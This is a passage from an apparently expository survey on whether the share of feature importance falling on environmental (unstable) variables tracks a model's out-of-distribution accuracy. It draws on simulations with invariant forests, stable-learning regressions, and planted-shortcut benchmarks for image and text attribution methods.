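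These results are about single predictions, so they are a weaker objection to the environmental share, which averages absolute Shapley values over a whole dataset. In the one-input example, that average is zero only if the output is constant across the data, so it would not miss the second model. It could still hide where the model is sensitive, which matters if a new hospital has many patients in a range that was rare in training. The theorems don't apply to permutation importance, which measures a loss of accuracy over a dataset. They do apply when someone explains one patient's prediction by the share of its attribution that falls on environmental variables.

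*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated, because equally accurate models then rely on different features. The paper includes a version of the proof checked by the proof assistant Lean. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while attributions to groups can succeed. This gives some support to treating the environmental variables as a block.

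Direct testing avoids the problem because the analyst changes the input and looks at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many tries this takes. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature. An output that differs by $\varepsilon$ at one point must then differ to some extent over a whole stretch around that point, so random tries within a range of width $\delta$ will eventually land there. A test with $n$ tries never flags an insensitive model and detects a sensitive one with probability

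$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $L = 1$, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, each try succeeds with probability 0.4, so five tries detect the sensitivity 92% of the time. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that over 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 tries, which is feasible for most tabular models.

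The same approach can measure harm under a shift that the analyst specifies. In the linear example, an analyst with labelled training data could replace $Z$ with newly generated values of $aY + M$, using $a = 0$ or $a = -1$, run the model again, and find errors of 1.5 and 3.5 respectively. This shows how large the model's error would be if the billing code changed in that way, but not how likely such a change is, which depends on the hospitals.

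### From importance to statistical dependence

Scientists often use importance to learn about the data instead of the model. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) explains when this is legitimate. A feature may be associated with the target by itself, or it may add information once all other features are known. Neither implies the other, and no single score can reveal both. In the drift example, $Z$ is unrelated to $Y$ by itself but very informative once $X$ is known. An exact copy of a useful feature is associated with the target by itself but adds nothing once the original is known.

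The table gives their main results for nonzero scores. "Optimal" means that no model could have a lower expected squared error or log loss (a penalty on predicted probabilities).

| Result | Assumption needed | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffling raises the error | The feature is independent of the other features once the target is known | Associated with the target by itself |
| Shuffling among samples with the same other features raises the error | None | Adds information to all other features |
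| Refitting without the feature raises the error | Both models are optimal | Adds information to all other features |
| A model with only this feature beats a constant prediction | Both predictions are optimal | Associated with the target by itself |
| The feature's conditional Shapley share of accuracy is not zero | The model is optimal | Adds information to at least one set of other features, possibly the empty set |

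Conditional shuffling needs no assumption because, if a feature adds no information about the target beyond the other features, exchanging its values between samples whose other features match leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Any increase in the average error therefore proves that the feature adds something. In practice, the analyst has to estimate which values are exchangeable, and sampling error remains.

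The assumption behind ordinary shuffling is much harder to meet. Ewald and colleagues give the example of a model $x_1 - x_2$, where the two features are copies of each other and unrelated to the target, so the output is always zero. Shuffling $x_1$ stops the features from cancelling and raises the squared error from 1 to 3. In their simulation, a fitted linear model contained the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$ for two near-copies unrelated to the target, and both features came out as relevant under permutation importance.

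A score of zero requires even more care. If a feature affects only how much the target varies, and not its average, a model that predicts the average perfectly will not use it. Concluding from a score of zero that there is no association requires a model that is optimal for log loss, which nobody can be certain of having, and ordinary shuffling also requires the independence assumptions.

Their analysis covers loss-based measures, so it provides no rule for split-frequency or impurity importance. The argument for conditional shuffling extends to groups of variables. Suppose the environmental variables are shuffled together among samples with the same stable variables. If the error rises, the environmental variables carry information about the target that the stable ones lack. Kuang and colleagues' condition, under which a well-specified model can omit the environmental variables, is then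 false for those data, and poor fitting alone can't explain the environmental variables' share of importance.

### From dependence to cause

Evidence of dependence is still not evidence of cause. Ewald and colleagues use the example of a doctor who knows which symptoms are associated with a disease. Treating the symptoms doesn't affect the disease, and learning what an intervention would do takes experiments or causal knowledge. The two versions of $Z$ in this section show how far apart the possible claims are:

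| Claim about $Z$ | Billing code, $Z = aY + M$ with $a = 1$ | Recorded drift, $Z = D$ |
|---|---|---|
| Changing only this input changes the output | yes | yes |
| It is associated with the target by itself | yes | no |
| It adds information to the other input | yes | yes |
| Changing it in the world changes the target | no | no |
| It makes the fixed model worse than one without it elsewhere | if $a$ leaves the range 0.38 to 2.62 | no, while the record stays accurate |

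Importance can also be a misleading measure of a true cause's effect. In the billing code example, raising $S$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, but the weight on $S$ is only 0.5 because the model also includes $Z$, which is an effect of $Y$ and already reflects part of the influence of $S$. In the model trained at $a = 2$, the weight on $S$ falls to 0.2, although the effect of $S$ on $Y$ is unchanged. A smaller stable share here would result from better billing records and would not be evidence about the disease.

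A cause can even have no importance. Suppose a drug affects the risk of a stroke only by lowering blood pressure. Once a model includes an accurate blood pressure reading, the drug adds no information. Conditional shuffling and refitting would both give it a score of zero, although giving the drug to patients would still prevent strokes.

To read an importance as an effect on the target, the analyst needs several further assumptions:

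- The variable comes before the target in the causal order, so that the association can't run from the target to the variable.
- The model includes enough variables to account for every common cause of the two.
- The other inputs include no effects of the target. They also include no intermediate steps, such as blood pressure in the stroke example, if the total effect is of interest.
- The model is a good approximation of the average target for given inputs, and the data contain enough samples with different values of the variable for otherwise similar patients.

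The first three are claims about the causal graph, and predictive accuracy can't confirm them. A model may be more accurate because it violates them, as the billing code example shows. Sarpong and Commey write that a class of attributions from Janzing and colleagues can be read causally, but only if the user has specified the causal graph correctly and the model approximates the average well. An experiment that assigns the variable at random can replace the assumptions about common causes.

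Any causal information in the split therefore comes from the labels, not the importances. If invariant causal prediction reports a variable as stable, and its assumptions hold, that variable is probably a cause of the target whether the model gives it 1% of the importance or 90%. The label "environmental" is much weaker evidence that a variable is not a cause, because a hidden confounder can make a real cause look unstable, and Machlanski and colleagues note that datasets rarely include every cause. If someone suspects that an important variable is confounded, Haufe and colleagues would first ask whether it might be a cause, an effect or a suppressor, and the answer depends on how the data were generated.

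## Simulations in which the right split is known

Researchers write the equations in a simulation, so they know which variables are environmental. If the environmental share still fails to track accuracy in a new environment, mislabeled variables can't be the reason. The most complete test of this kind is the experiment in which Liao and colleagues first summed importance by group.

### The invariant forest on a classification task

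The classification data extend the two-variable example to $d$ stable and $d$ environmental variables, with $d$ equal to 2, 5, 10 or 20. The flip probability is still 0.3 for the stable variables. For the environmental variables, it is still 0.1 and 0.4 in the two training environments and 0.7 in the test environment. The simulation adds normal noise of variance 1 to each variable, which makes any single variable a weak predictor.

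Liao and colleagues grew forests of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 10. They varied $\lambda$, the weight of their penalty on splits that behave differently across the training environments, and repeated each experiment five times. At $d = 20$, split-frequency importance summed to 2.84 for the stable and 5.44 for the environmental variables in the ordinary forest, and to 5.90 and 3.31 at $\lambda = 10$. Converting all their sums to shares gives the following table, where each cell has the environmental share first and the test accuracy second:

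| $d$ | Ordinary forest | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ | $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% / 48.7% | 36% / 50.2% | 32% / 51.2% | 32% / 51.1% |
| 5 | 56% / 47.6% | 39% / 52.2% | 34% / 55.0% | 33% / 55.1% |
| 10 | 62% / 43.3% | 42% / 51.3% | 37% / 53.1% | 35% / 54.9% |
| 20 | 66% / 40.1% | 41% / 52.6% | 38% / 55.1% | 36% / 57.4% |

Within a row, the share tracks accuracy very well. The correlation between the two is about −0.98 or stronger in all four tasks, although each task has only four forests and they differ mainly in the penalty. (The importance sums in the first column carry the label of both an ordinary forest and the penalised forest at $\lambda = 0$. These are not quite the same, because the penalised forest considers all variables at every split, so the shares and accuracies in that column may come from slightly different forests.)

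The relation does not hold between rows. At $\lambda = 10$, the share rises from 32% to 36% as $d$ grows from 2 to 20, but accuracy also rises, from 51.1% to 57.4%. The correlation over all sixteen forests is −0.88, though nearly all of it comes from the difference between the ordinary forests and the penalised ones. Among the twelve penalised forests, it is only −0.14.

### Why one share goes with several accuracies

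A simple linear rule explains most of this pattern. Suppose the rule adds up the inputs with a weight of $w_S$ on each stable variable and $w_E$ on each environmental one, and predicts 1 if the total is above its midpoint. In the test environment, stable variables agree with the label 70% of the time before the noise and environmental variables 30% of the time, so the two groups pull in opposite directions with equal strength. By a normal approximation, the rule's accuracy is

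$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.2\sqrt d}{1.1}\cdot\frac{w_S - w_E}{\sqrt{w_S^2 + w_E^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The 0.2 is half the gap between a variable's averages for the two labels, and 1.1 is its standard deviation once the label is known. The table compares the forests with rules that put the same share of their weight on the environmental variables:

| $d$ | Ordinary forest | Rule with the same share | Forest at $\lambda = 10$ | Rule with the same share | Rule on stable variables only |
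|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.7% | 49.2% | 51.1% | 55.0% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 47.6% | 47.4% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 65.8% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 42.7% | 54.9% | 59.3% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 40.1% | 36.5% | 57.4% | 62.2% | 79.2% |

The rule closely predicts the accuracy of the ordinary forests, except at $d = 20$. If the share is exactly 50%, the groups cancel and accuracy is 50% for any $d$. If the share is below 50%, accuracy is above chance and the factor $\sqrt d$ magnifies the advantage, so a forest with a share of 36% and forty inputs can be more accurate than one with a share of 32% and four inputs. All sixteen forests fall on the side of chance that the rule predicts.

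The turning point at 50% is specific to this simulation and arises because the flip probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 are equally far from 0.5. If the flip probability in the test environment were 0.5, the environmental variables would be pure noise, and a rule with any share below 100% would still do better than chance.

The last column shows that at $d = 20$, a rule that used only the stable variables would score about 79%, nearly 22 points more than the penalised forest. (The approximation seems good enough for this comparison. At $d = 2$ the exact figure is 60.4%.) By the rule's arithmetic, about 17 of those points are due to the remaining environmental share. The forest loses another 5 for other reasons, perhaps because trees are poor at adding up twenty weak signals. Even a single split at 0.5 on one stable variable would be right 57.7% of the time in every environment, slightly better than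 the best forest in the experiment.

Raising $\lambda$ from 5 to 10 barely lowers the share, which seems to level off at about a third, possibly because the trees are deep. The two importance sums at $d = 20$ and $\lambda = 10$ add up to 9.2, so an average training sample passes through more than nine of a possible ten splits. Nodes that deep contain few samples from each environment, which makes both the impurity and the penalty hard to estimate, and the choice of variable there may be close to random. Split frequency still gives each sample at such a split the same weight as a sample at the root.

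### The same forest on a regression task

In the regression data, the target is the sum of $d$ independent stable variables, each with variance 1, plus noise of variance $d$. The single environmental variable equals the target plus further noise, whose variance is $0.01d$ in the first training environment, $4d$ in the second and $25d$ in the test environment. The variable therefore predicts the target almost perfectly in the first training environment but is nearly useless in the test environment.

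Liao and colleagues report each forest's squared error relative to that of the ordinary forest:

| $d$ | Even-spread baseline | Share, ordinary forest | Share, $\lambda = 10$ | Relative error, $\lambda = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 43% | 19% | 0.796 |
| 5 | 17% | 35% | 15% | 0.761 |
| 10 | 9% | 31% | 12% | 0.721 |
| 20 | 5% | 29% | 9% | 0.684 |

Again the penalty reduced both the share and the error within each task, but the weakest penalty, $\lambda = 1$, had little effect. It lowered the share by less than two points in all four tasks and changed the error by about 2% at most, and in two tasks the error rose.

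Relative errors can't be compared between tasks, because the ordinary forest may itself do better in one task than in another. But Liao and colleagues also tested linear regression, whose error can be calculated and used to estimate the forest's. With plenty of training data, least squares would put a weight of 0.333 on the environmental variable and have an error of $3.21d$ in the test environment. Its reported error was 2.095 times that of the ordinary forest at $d = 2$ and 1.348 times at $d = 20$, so the forest's error must have been about $1.53d$ and $2.38d$ respectively. At $d = 20$, the ordinary forest was therefore probably worse than always predicting the average target, which would give an error of $2d$.

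By the same estimate, the forest's error at $\lambda = 10$ grows from $1.22d$ to $1.63d$ as $d$ goes from 2 to 20, while the best model on the stable variables has an error of $d$. The share halves over this range, even though the forest's error moves further from the best attainable. This mismatch is the reverse of the one in classification, where share and accuracy rose together.

Dividing the share by its baseline ranks the eight forests in the table in the same order as their estimated error. As $d$ increases, this ratio rises from 0.6 to 1.9 for the penalised forest and from 1.3 to 6.1 for the ordinary one. This is only weak support for reporting the baseline, because the ratio and the error both increase with $d$ and may have nothing else in common. In the classification task the baseline is always 50%, so dividing by it doesn't change the order.

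Liao and colleagues also ran the forest on real data about stock returns, energy use and air pollution. On yearly stock returns, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 56.8% at $\lambda = 10$. On versions of the energy and air-quality data, the penalised forest's error ranged from about 15% below the ordinary forest's to 9% above it. They give no split for any of these datasets, since nobody knows which variables are environmental. The forest may have improved because it relied less on unstable variables, or because almost any penalty discourages overfitting.

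### Other rules for growing trees

Researchers have also tested other changes to the splitting rule in simulations with known groups. *Introducing the Time Robust Tree* (Moneda, 2021) treats each time period as an environment. The algorithm calculates the impurity of every candidate split in each period and keeps the split with the lowest impurity in its worst period.

In Moneda's simulation, $X_1$ is a stable cause of a hidden score, and the label is 1 if the score exceeds 0.5. $X_2$ equals the score exactly in the first training period and is random noise in every later one. The measure of performance is AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses:

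| Model | AUC in training | AUC in later periods |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Time Robust Tree | 0.83 | 0.81 |

$X_1$ alone can reach an AUC of about 0.84, so the Time Robust Tree comes close to the best attainable result. Moneda didn't report importances, but the small drop and near-optimal score suggest that the tree relied little on $X_2$. Over ten resampled datasets, however, the Time Robust Tree was clearly better only when Moneda chose the settings by their performance in the worst period. With ordinary cross-validation, the two kinds of tree performed similarly. *Time Robust Trees* (Moneda and Mauá, 2022) also reports better long-term performance on real data.

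*Era Splitting* (DeLise, 2024) applies a similar idea to gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The paper proposes two new rules for choosing splits. One averages a split's gain over the environments. The other measures how consistent the split's direction is across environments, where direction means which side has the higher average target.

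The data have 18 inputs. Two contain the stable signal, a pair of interlocking spirals that are hard to separate. The other 16 contain two clusters that are easy to separate but change position between the 16 training environments. In the test data, random noise replaces the clusters. The best test accuracy among the random configurations DeLise tried was 52% for ordinary boosting, 88% for the averaging rule and 96% for the direction rule. A configuration chosen without the test data would probably score lower.

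DeLise plotted each model's predictions against the two spiral inputs instead of summing importances. The plots showed that both new models had learned the spirals and the ordinary model had not. When only two inputs carry the stable signal, such a plot is probably more informative than the clusters' share of total importance. In this task, that share would be 89% if importance were spread evenly across the inputs, so even a model with a share of 50% would look good by comparison.

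These rules don't all detect the same kind of instability. In the original two-variable example, $X_1$ agrees with the label 70% of the time in both training environments, and $X_2$ agrees 90% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The scores at the root are:

| Rule | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity of the pooled data (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.375 | $X_2$ |
| Average impurity over environments (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.33 | $X_2$ |
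| Impurity in the worst environment (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.48 | $X_1$ |
| Agreement in direction (higher is better) | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Changing-rate penalty with $\lambda = 1$ (lower is better) | 0.42 | 5.375 | $X_1$ |

Averaging makes $X_2$ look even better than pooling does, because its 90% in the first environment outweighs its 60% in the second. Moneda found the same failure in another small example. The direction rule can't separate the variables, since $X_2$ reverses only in the test environment. Judging by the worst environment works here, but only because 60% is less than 70%. If $X_2$ agreed with the label 75% of the time in the second environment, that rule would also select $X_2$, which would still be unstable.

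### Summed weights in linear simulations

Linear simulations have tracked the stable and environmental variables separately for longer, using their coefficients. "Invariant Risk Minimization" reports eight variants of a simulation with ten causal and ten non-causal inputs. The paper's method estimated both sets of weights most accurately in all eight, with errors usually orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary training.

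Half of the variants mixed the columns, so that each observed input combined causal and non-causal variables. The mixing had to be undone before the weights could be scored. An analyst with real data can't do that, and the mixed columns can't be usefully labelled as stable or environmental. Suppose a table has only two columns, $(S+Z)/\sqrt2$ and $(S-Z)/\sqrt2$, where $S$ is a stable variable and $Z$ an environmental one. A model that outputs $S$ has weights of 0.71 and 0.71 on the two columns, while a model that outputs $Z$ has weights of 0.71 and −0.71. Each column has the same absolute weight in both models, so summing absolute weights can't distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one, however the columns are sorted. Composite scores and ratios in ordinary tables may have this problem in a milder form.

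In research on stable learning, which reweights training samples to remove misleading correlations, the environmental weight has a different origin. Kuang and colleagues give the unstable variables no effect at all on the target. Linear regression still puts weight on them because it omits part of the stable variables' effect, such as the product of two of them. For a single unstable variable $V$ that is uncorrelated with the included stable variables, the weight is

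$$\hat\beta_V = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V\,g(S)]}{\mathbb{E}[V^2]},$$

where $g(S)$ is the omitted part. Let $g(S) = S_1S_2$, with $S_1$ and $S_2$ independent and standard normal, and let $V$ equal this product plus noise of variance 1 in the training data. The regression then gives $V$ a weight of 0.5. Adding a column for $S_1S_2$ reduces that weight to zero without any data from another environment. In the forest experiment, by contrast, the environmental variables carry real information about the label during training, so a more flexible model would go on using them. A large share may thus call for a better model in one case and for data from other environments in the other.

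In their 2018 simulations, Kuang and colleagues created the misleading correlation by choosing which samples to keep. They kept a sample with probability $r$ if an unstable variable matched a quantity computed from the stable variables, and with probability $1-r$ otherwise. If the two match in half of the original samples, they match in a fraction $r$ of the selected ones. Hospitals that admit different kinds of patients could produce an unstable variable this way without any change in the disease or in how doctors record it.

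Reweighting can reverse the selection, but it reduces the effective sample size. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* that, with unlimited data, weights that make all inputs independent would remove every unstable coefficient. With finite data, the estimates become noisy. Suppose two binary inputs, each equally often 0 and 1, match in 90% of samples. Making them independent requires a weight of 0.56 for each matching sample and 5 for each of the others. Estimates from 1,000 samples are then about as precise as estimates from 360 equally weighted ones. Yu and colleagues average several sets of sample weights computed from different random starting points, which reduces the error of the estimated coefficients.

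Noise of this kind affects the split because errors in absolute weights add up instead of cancelling. If a coefficient is truly zero and its estimate has a standard error of 0.03, the estimate's absolute value averages 0.024, and twenty such variables add up to 0.48. This could partly explain why, with forty variables, least squares and reweighting had similar sums on the unstable group but quite different spreads of error. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) uses this sum to measure the reliance left after training. Reweighting alone always left clearly nonzero coefficients on the unstable variables, especially in small samples. The paper's own method sometimes reduced the sum by one or two orders of magnitude.

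Raw coefficients also depend on units. *Feature Matching Intervention* (Li and Xie, 2025) simulates a version of the cows and camels problem in which the animal features are a hundred times smaller than the background features. With the same number of features in each group, a linear model that relied equally on both groups would need weights a hundred times larger on the animal features. Its environmental share by raw weight would be about 1%, although half of its output would come from the background. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input fixes this.

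Li and Xie report only the test error, which averaged between 0.41 and 0.45 for four existing methods and was 0.00 for their own. Their method trains a model in the ordinary way, selects samples in which its predictions carry no information about the label, and trains a second model on those samples. Feature importance shares would add nothing to an error of zero. An error of 0.43 is harder to interpret because it could come from reliance on the background or from a failure to learn much, and importances by group would have helped distinguish the two.

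A simulation by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring importance by group. They generated eight stable and eight spurious features, set all inputs outside a chosen subset to zero, and measured how strongly the network's internal representation responded to that subset. With two popular invariance penalties, the representation responded far less to some stable features than to others, and in extreme cases hardly at all. Such a network could have a low environmental share and still neglect much of the information it could safely use. The stable group's total importance wouldn't reveal this if the remaining features were strong enough, so it seems worth checking the importance of each stable feature too.

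### An index that needs no sorted variables

An alternative diagnostic does not require labelling variables as stable or environmental. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function*, Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021) estimate how much a trained model would change if one training environment were given slightly more weight. If the model uses only relations that hold in every environment, the change should be about the same for each.

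They apply the test to the last part of a neural network, which turns learned features into predictions. With $\gamma$ for its parameters, $\ell_e$ for the average loss in environment $e$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, the influence of that environment is

$$\mathrm{IF}_e = -H^{-1}\nabla_\gamma\,\ell_e.$$

The index is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of $\mathrm{IF}_e$ across the environments. For a regression with a single weight and an input that varies equally in all environments, $\mathrm{IF}_e$ is the best weight in environment $e$ minus the pooled weight. In the two-variable example, with values coded as −1 and 1, the best weight on $X_2$ alone is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other, and the pooled weight is 0.5. The influences are therefore 0.3 and −0.3, and their variance is 0.09. For $X_1$ alone, the weight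 is 0.4 in both environments, so the variance is zero.

With real samples the variance is never exactly zero, so Ye and colleagues also compute the index after randomly reassigning all samples to artificial environments. An index far above this shuffled value means the model has learned something that varies between the real environments.

They tested the index on coloured handwritten digits, where shape is the stable cue and colour the environmental one. They used two invariance methods and two sets of training environments, and trained 400 networks at each of five penalty strengths. Across the two sets of environments, the correlation between the index and accuracy in the worst possible environment was −0.97 and −0.98 for one method, and −0.84 and −0.95 for invariant risk minimization. Three of these correlations are close to those within the forest tasks, but the −0.84 is clearly weaker.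 All four are based on many more models than the forest correlations, but they have the same limitation, because they compare models that differ only in the strength of a penalty on a single task.

The index suits learned features and mixed columns, which nobody can sort by hand into stable and environmental. It requires environment labels and a loss with second derivatives, so it can't replace the split for a decision forest. It also doesn't identify the variables responsible for spurious reliance. Like a statistical test for stability, it misses a cue that is constant across the training environments but changes later.

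A low value is also ambiguous, since either the model is invariant or the environments are too alike to expose the problem. When Ye and colleagues varied how much the colour cue differed between five training environments, the index of ordinarily trained models correlated with that difference at 0.99. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity for its own measure of diversity. Computed on the features of an ordinary model, the measure indicates whether the environments expose spurious variation. During invariant training, it can fall because the model is suppressing colour, even if the environments haven't changed. In the paper's linear simulation, more diverse environments improved both ordinary and invariant training, with invariant training gaining more in its worst group.

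Ye and colleagues then tried the index on ordinary photographs, training on three image collections and testing on a fourth:

| Training method | Index compared with shuffled value | Accuracy on the training collections | Accuracy on the new collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup, which blends pairs of images | about equal | 84.2% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary training | about equal | 83.3% | 62.8% |
| Group DRO, which focuses on the worst environment | clearly higher | 80.7% | 60.2% |

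They count this as a success because the method with the high index did worst on the new collection. But ranking the three methods by accuracy on the training collections gives the same order without the index. All three also lost between 20 and 21 points on the new photographs, so a low index did not go with a smaller loss.

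## Experiments with planted shortcuts in image and language models

Images and text have no named columns to label as stable or environmental. To test the split on them, researchers plant a shortcut, such as a tag in the corner of every X-ray of one class, and train a model on the altered data. They then know which part of the input is environmental, and they can confirm that the model uses it by adding the tag to other images and seeing whether the predictions change. A good attribution method should assign importance to the tag when the model relies on it and not otherwise.

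### From columns to regions, words and internal features

Attribution methods for images give each pixel a score, so pixels take the place of variables. The environmental share is the fraction of total absolute attribution that falls in the region containing the cue, and the even-spread baseline is the fraction of the image that this region covers.

A 30 by 30 pixel tag covers about 1% of a 299 by 299 image, so a 10% share of the attribution would be ten times the baseline. This ratio equals the average attribution inside the region divided by the average over the whole image, so studies that report regional averages measure nearly the same thing as the share.

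The cue may be in a different place in every picture, so the analyst has to mark its region in each one. Some cues have no region of their own. If the cue is a blurred background, for example, the analyst has to mark the whole background, and the attribution for that region includes anything else the model has learned from the background.

In text, the units are tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. One planted token has a baseline of about 5% in a 20-token review and about 0.5% in a 200-token review.

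The split can also be applied to a network's internal features, which are recurring patterns in the numbers that the network computes on the way to its output. A person reads texts that activate a feature and labels the feature as relevant or irrelevant to the task. The share is then the importance of the irrelevant features divided by the importance of all features. These labels depend on what a feature seems to mean, so they are closer to expert labels than to a statistical test between environments.

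### Benchmarks with known importance

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into pictures of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 pictures for every pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene, so the object carries no information about the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%.

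A good attribution method should therefore give the object's region much more attribution in the object network than in the scene network. Yang and Kim compare two networks because a low score for an irrelevant object proves little by itself, since a method that scored every pixel as zero would also give that result.

For a finer comparison, they trained ten scene networks, increasing the number of scene classes with a dog in every picture from one to ten. Bamboo forests always had the dog. Removing it lowered accuracy on bamboo forests by 14 to 21 points when six or fewer classes had the dog, but by at most 2 points when seven or more did.

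TCAV and GradCAM followed these losses most closely. TCAV takes example pictures of a concept, finds the direction in the network's activations that separates them from other pictures, and measures how strongly a class score responds to that direction. GradCAM draws a coarse heatmap from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The outputs of the other methods changed much less. Guided backpropagation, a variant that passes only positive signals back through the network, still outlined the dog when the dog was a useless cue. Because the losses drop suddenly between six and seven classes, the test mainly shows whether a method can separate a useful cue from a useless one, and provides less evidence that any method measures degrees of reliance.

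Yang and Kim also looked for false positives. They adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a picture had almost no effect on the network's output. Most methods still gave that region noticeably higher attribution in more than 80% of the pictures. The exceptions were GradCAM and the plain gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value seem especially prone to this error, since a conspicuous object changes the product even if it doesn't affect the output.

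For text, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted invented tokens in film reviews and in Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second token is also present.
- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

They enlarged each training set by 20% with altered examples, then used it to train BERT (an early transformer) and an LSTM (an older design that reads text in sequence). On a test set in which only the shortcut predicted the label, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data scored 50%, so the models trained on the enlarged sets must have used the planted tokens.

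Bastings and colleagues then checked what fraction of the top-ranked tokens were planted ones, looking at the top token for one-token shortcuts and the top two for the others. These are results for the longer film reviews:

| Attribution method | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | LSTM, single token | LSTM, token in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 99% | 87% | 100% | 50% |
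| Gradient times input | 59% | 35% | 100% | 35% |
| Integrated gradients, masked baseline | 99% | 62% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% | 77% | 100% | 66% |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions on copies of the text with random tokens masked. All four methods find the single token in the LSTM, but none reliably finds the two-token shortcut. A 50% score on the two-token shortcut can mean that a method always ranks one of the tokens first and ranks the other low.

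Small implementation choices matter as much as the choice of method. A gradient gives each token a list of numbers, which the analyst has to reduce to a single score. Across nine tasks, using the list's Euclidean length (its L2 norm) as the score found 87% to 100% of the planted tokens in BERT, while using the average found only 34% to 46%, probably because positive and negative entries cancel. Bastings and colleagues attribute another study's finding that gradients found only 12% to 13% of single-token shortcuts to this choice. BERT and the LSTM are small and old by current standards, so these results are more useful as a warning about such details than as a guide to which method to pick today.

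Every model in these text experiments used the shortcut, and every test example contained it. The experiments therefore measure how often a method misses a shortcut, but not how often it raises a false alarm. The researchers also knew which tokens to look for, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar model would not.

### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both problems in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added one of three cues to every training picture of one class: a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. The tag imitates the hospital-specific marks that real medical models can learn to use.

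A model's reliance on a cue was measured by adding the cue to pictures the model had assigned to other classes and counting how many it then moved to the cue's class. Models that moved more than 85% counted as shortcut models, and those that moved fewer than 10% for every cue and class counted as normal.

The experiments tested three families of explanation methods. The feature attribution methods included the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of a picture), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. The concept activation method was TCAV. The training-point ranking method used influence functions, which estimate how much each training picture affects the model's loss on a given test picture.

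For the attribution methods, they compared heatmaps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Four comparisons matter here:

| What they compared | What a high score means |
|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a picture with the cue, and a map that marks only the cue | The method reveals a known shortcut |
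| Shortcut and normal models' maps of a picture without the cue | The method gives little warning of an unknown shortcut |
| Shortcut and normal models' maps of a picture with the cue | The method cannot separate the two models |
| Normal model's map of a picture with the cue, and a map that marks only the cue | The method raises a false alarm |

When the user knew about the tag, the attribution methods did fairly well, scoring 0.47 to 0.88 on the first comparison. They did badly on the blur, scoring 0.13 to 0.35, so even a user who suspects a blurred background is unlikely to find it in these heatmaps.

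The false alarms are more damaging to the split. In the next table, each cell shows how closely the map of a tagged picture resembled a map of the tag alone, first for the shortcut models and then for the normal ones:

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
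| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The average gap between the two kinds of model is 0.16 for hands, 0.07 for knees and only 0.02 for dogs. With the plain gradient, the normal dog models' maps resembled the tag-only map more than the shortcut models' maps did. The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues show that some popular methods cannot be guaranteed to avoid such errors, but here the errors occurred in ordinary trained networks.

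However, these scores don't measure how much attribution fell on the tag. Structural similarity compares whole maps, and a map of the tag alone is dark almost everywhere, so any mostly dark map may resemble it to some degree. The share of attribution inside the tag, or the regional average that Yang and Kim used, would measure this more directly.

If nobody suspects the tag, the user may look only at pictures without it. On those pictures, the maps of shortcut and normal models had a similarity between 0.32 and 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, which scored 0.64 to 0.75. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not useful for detecting an unknown shortcut. By their own scale, though, most of these similarities are weak, so the maps did differ. The difference is hard to use because someone with a single model has no matching normal model to compare it with.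 The maps of two normal models might also differ as much.

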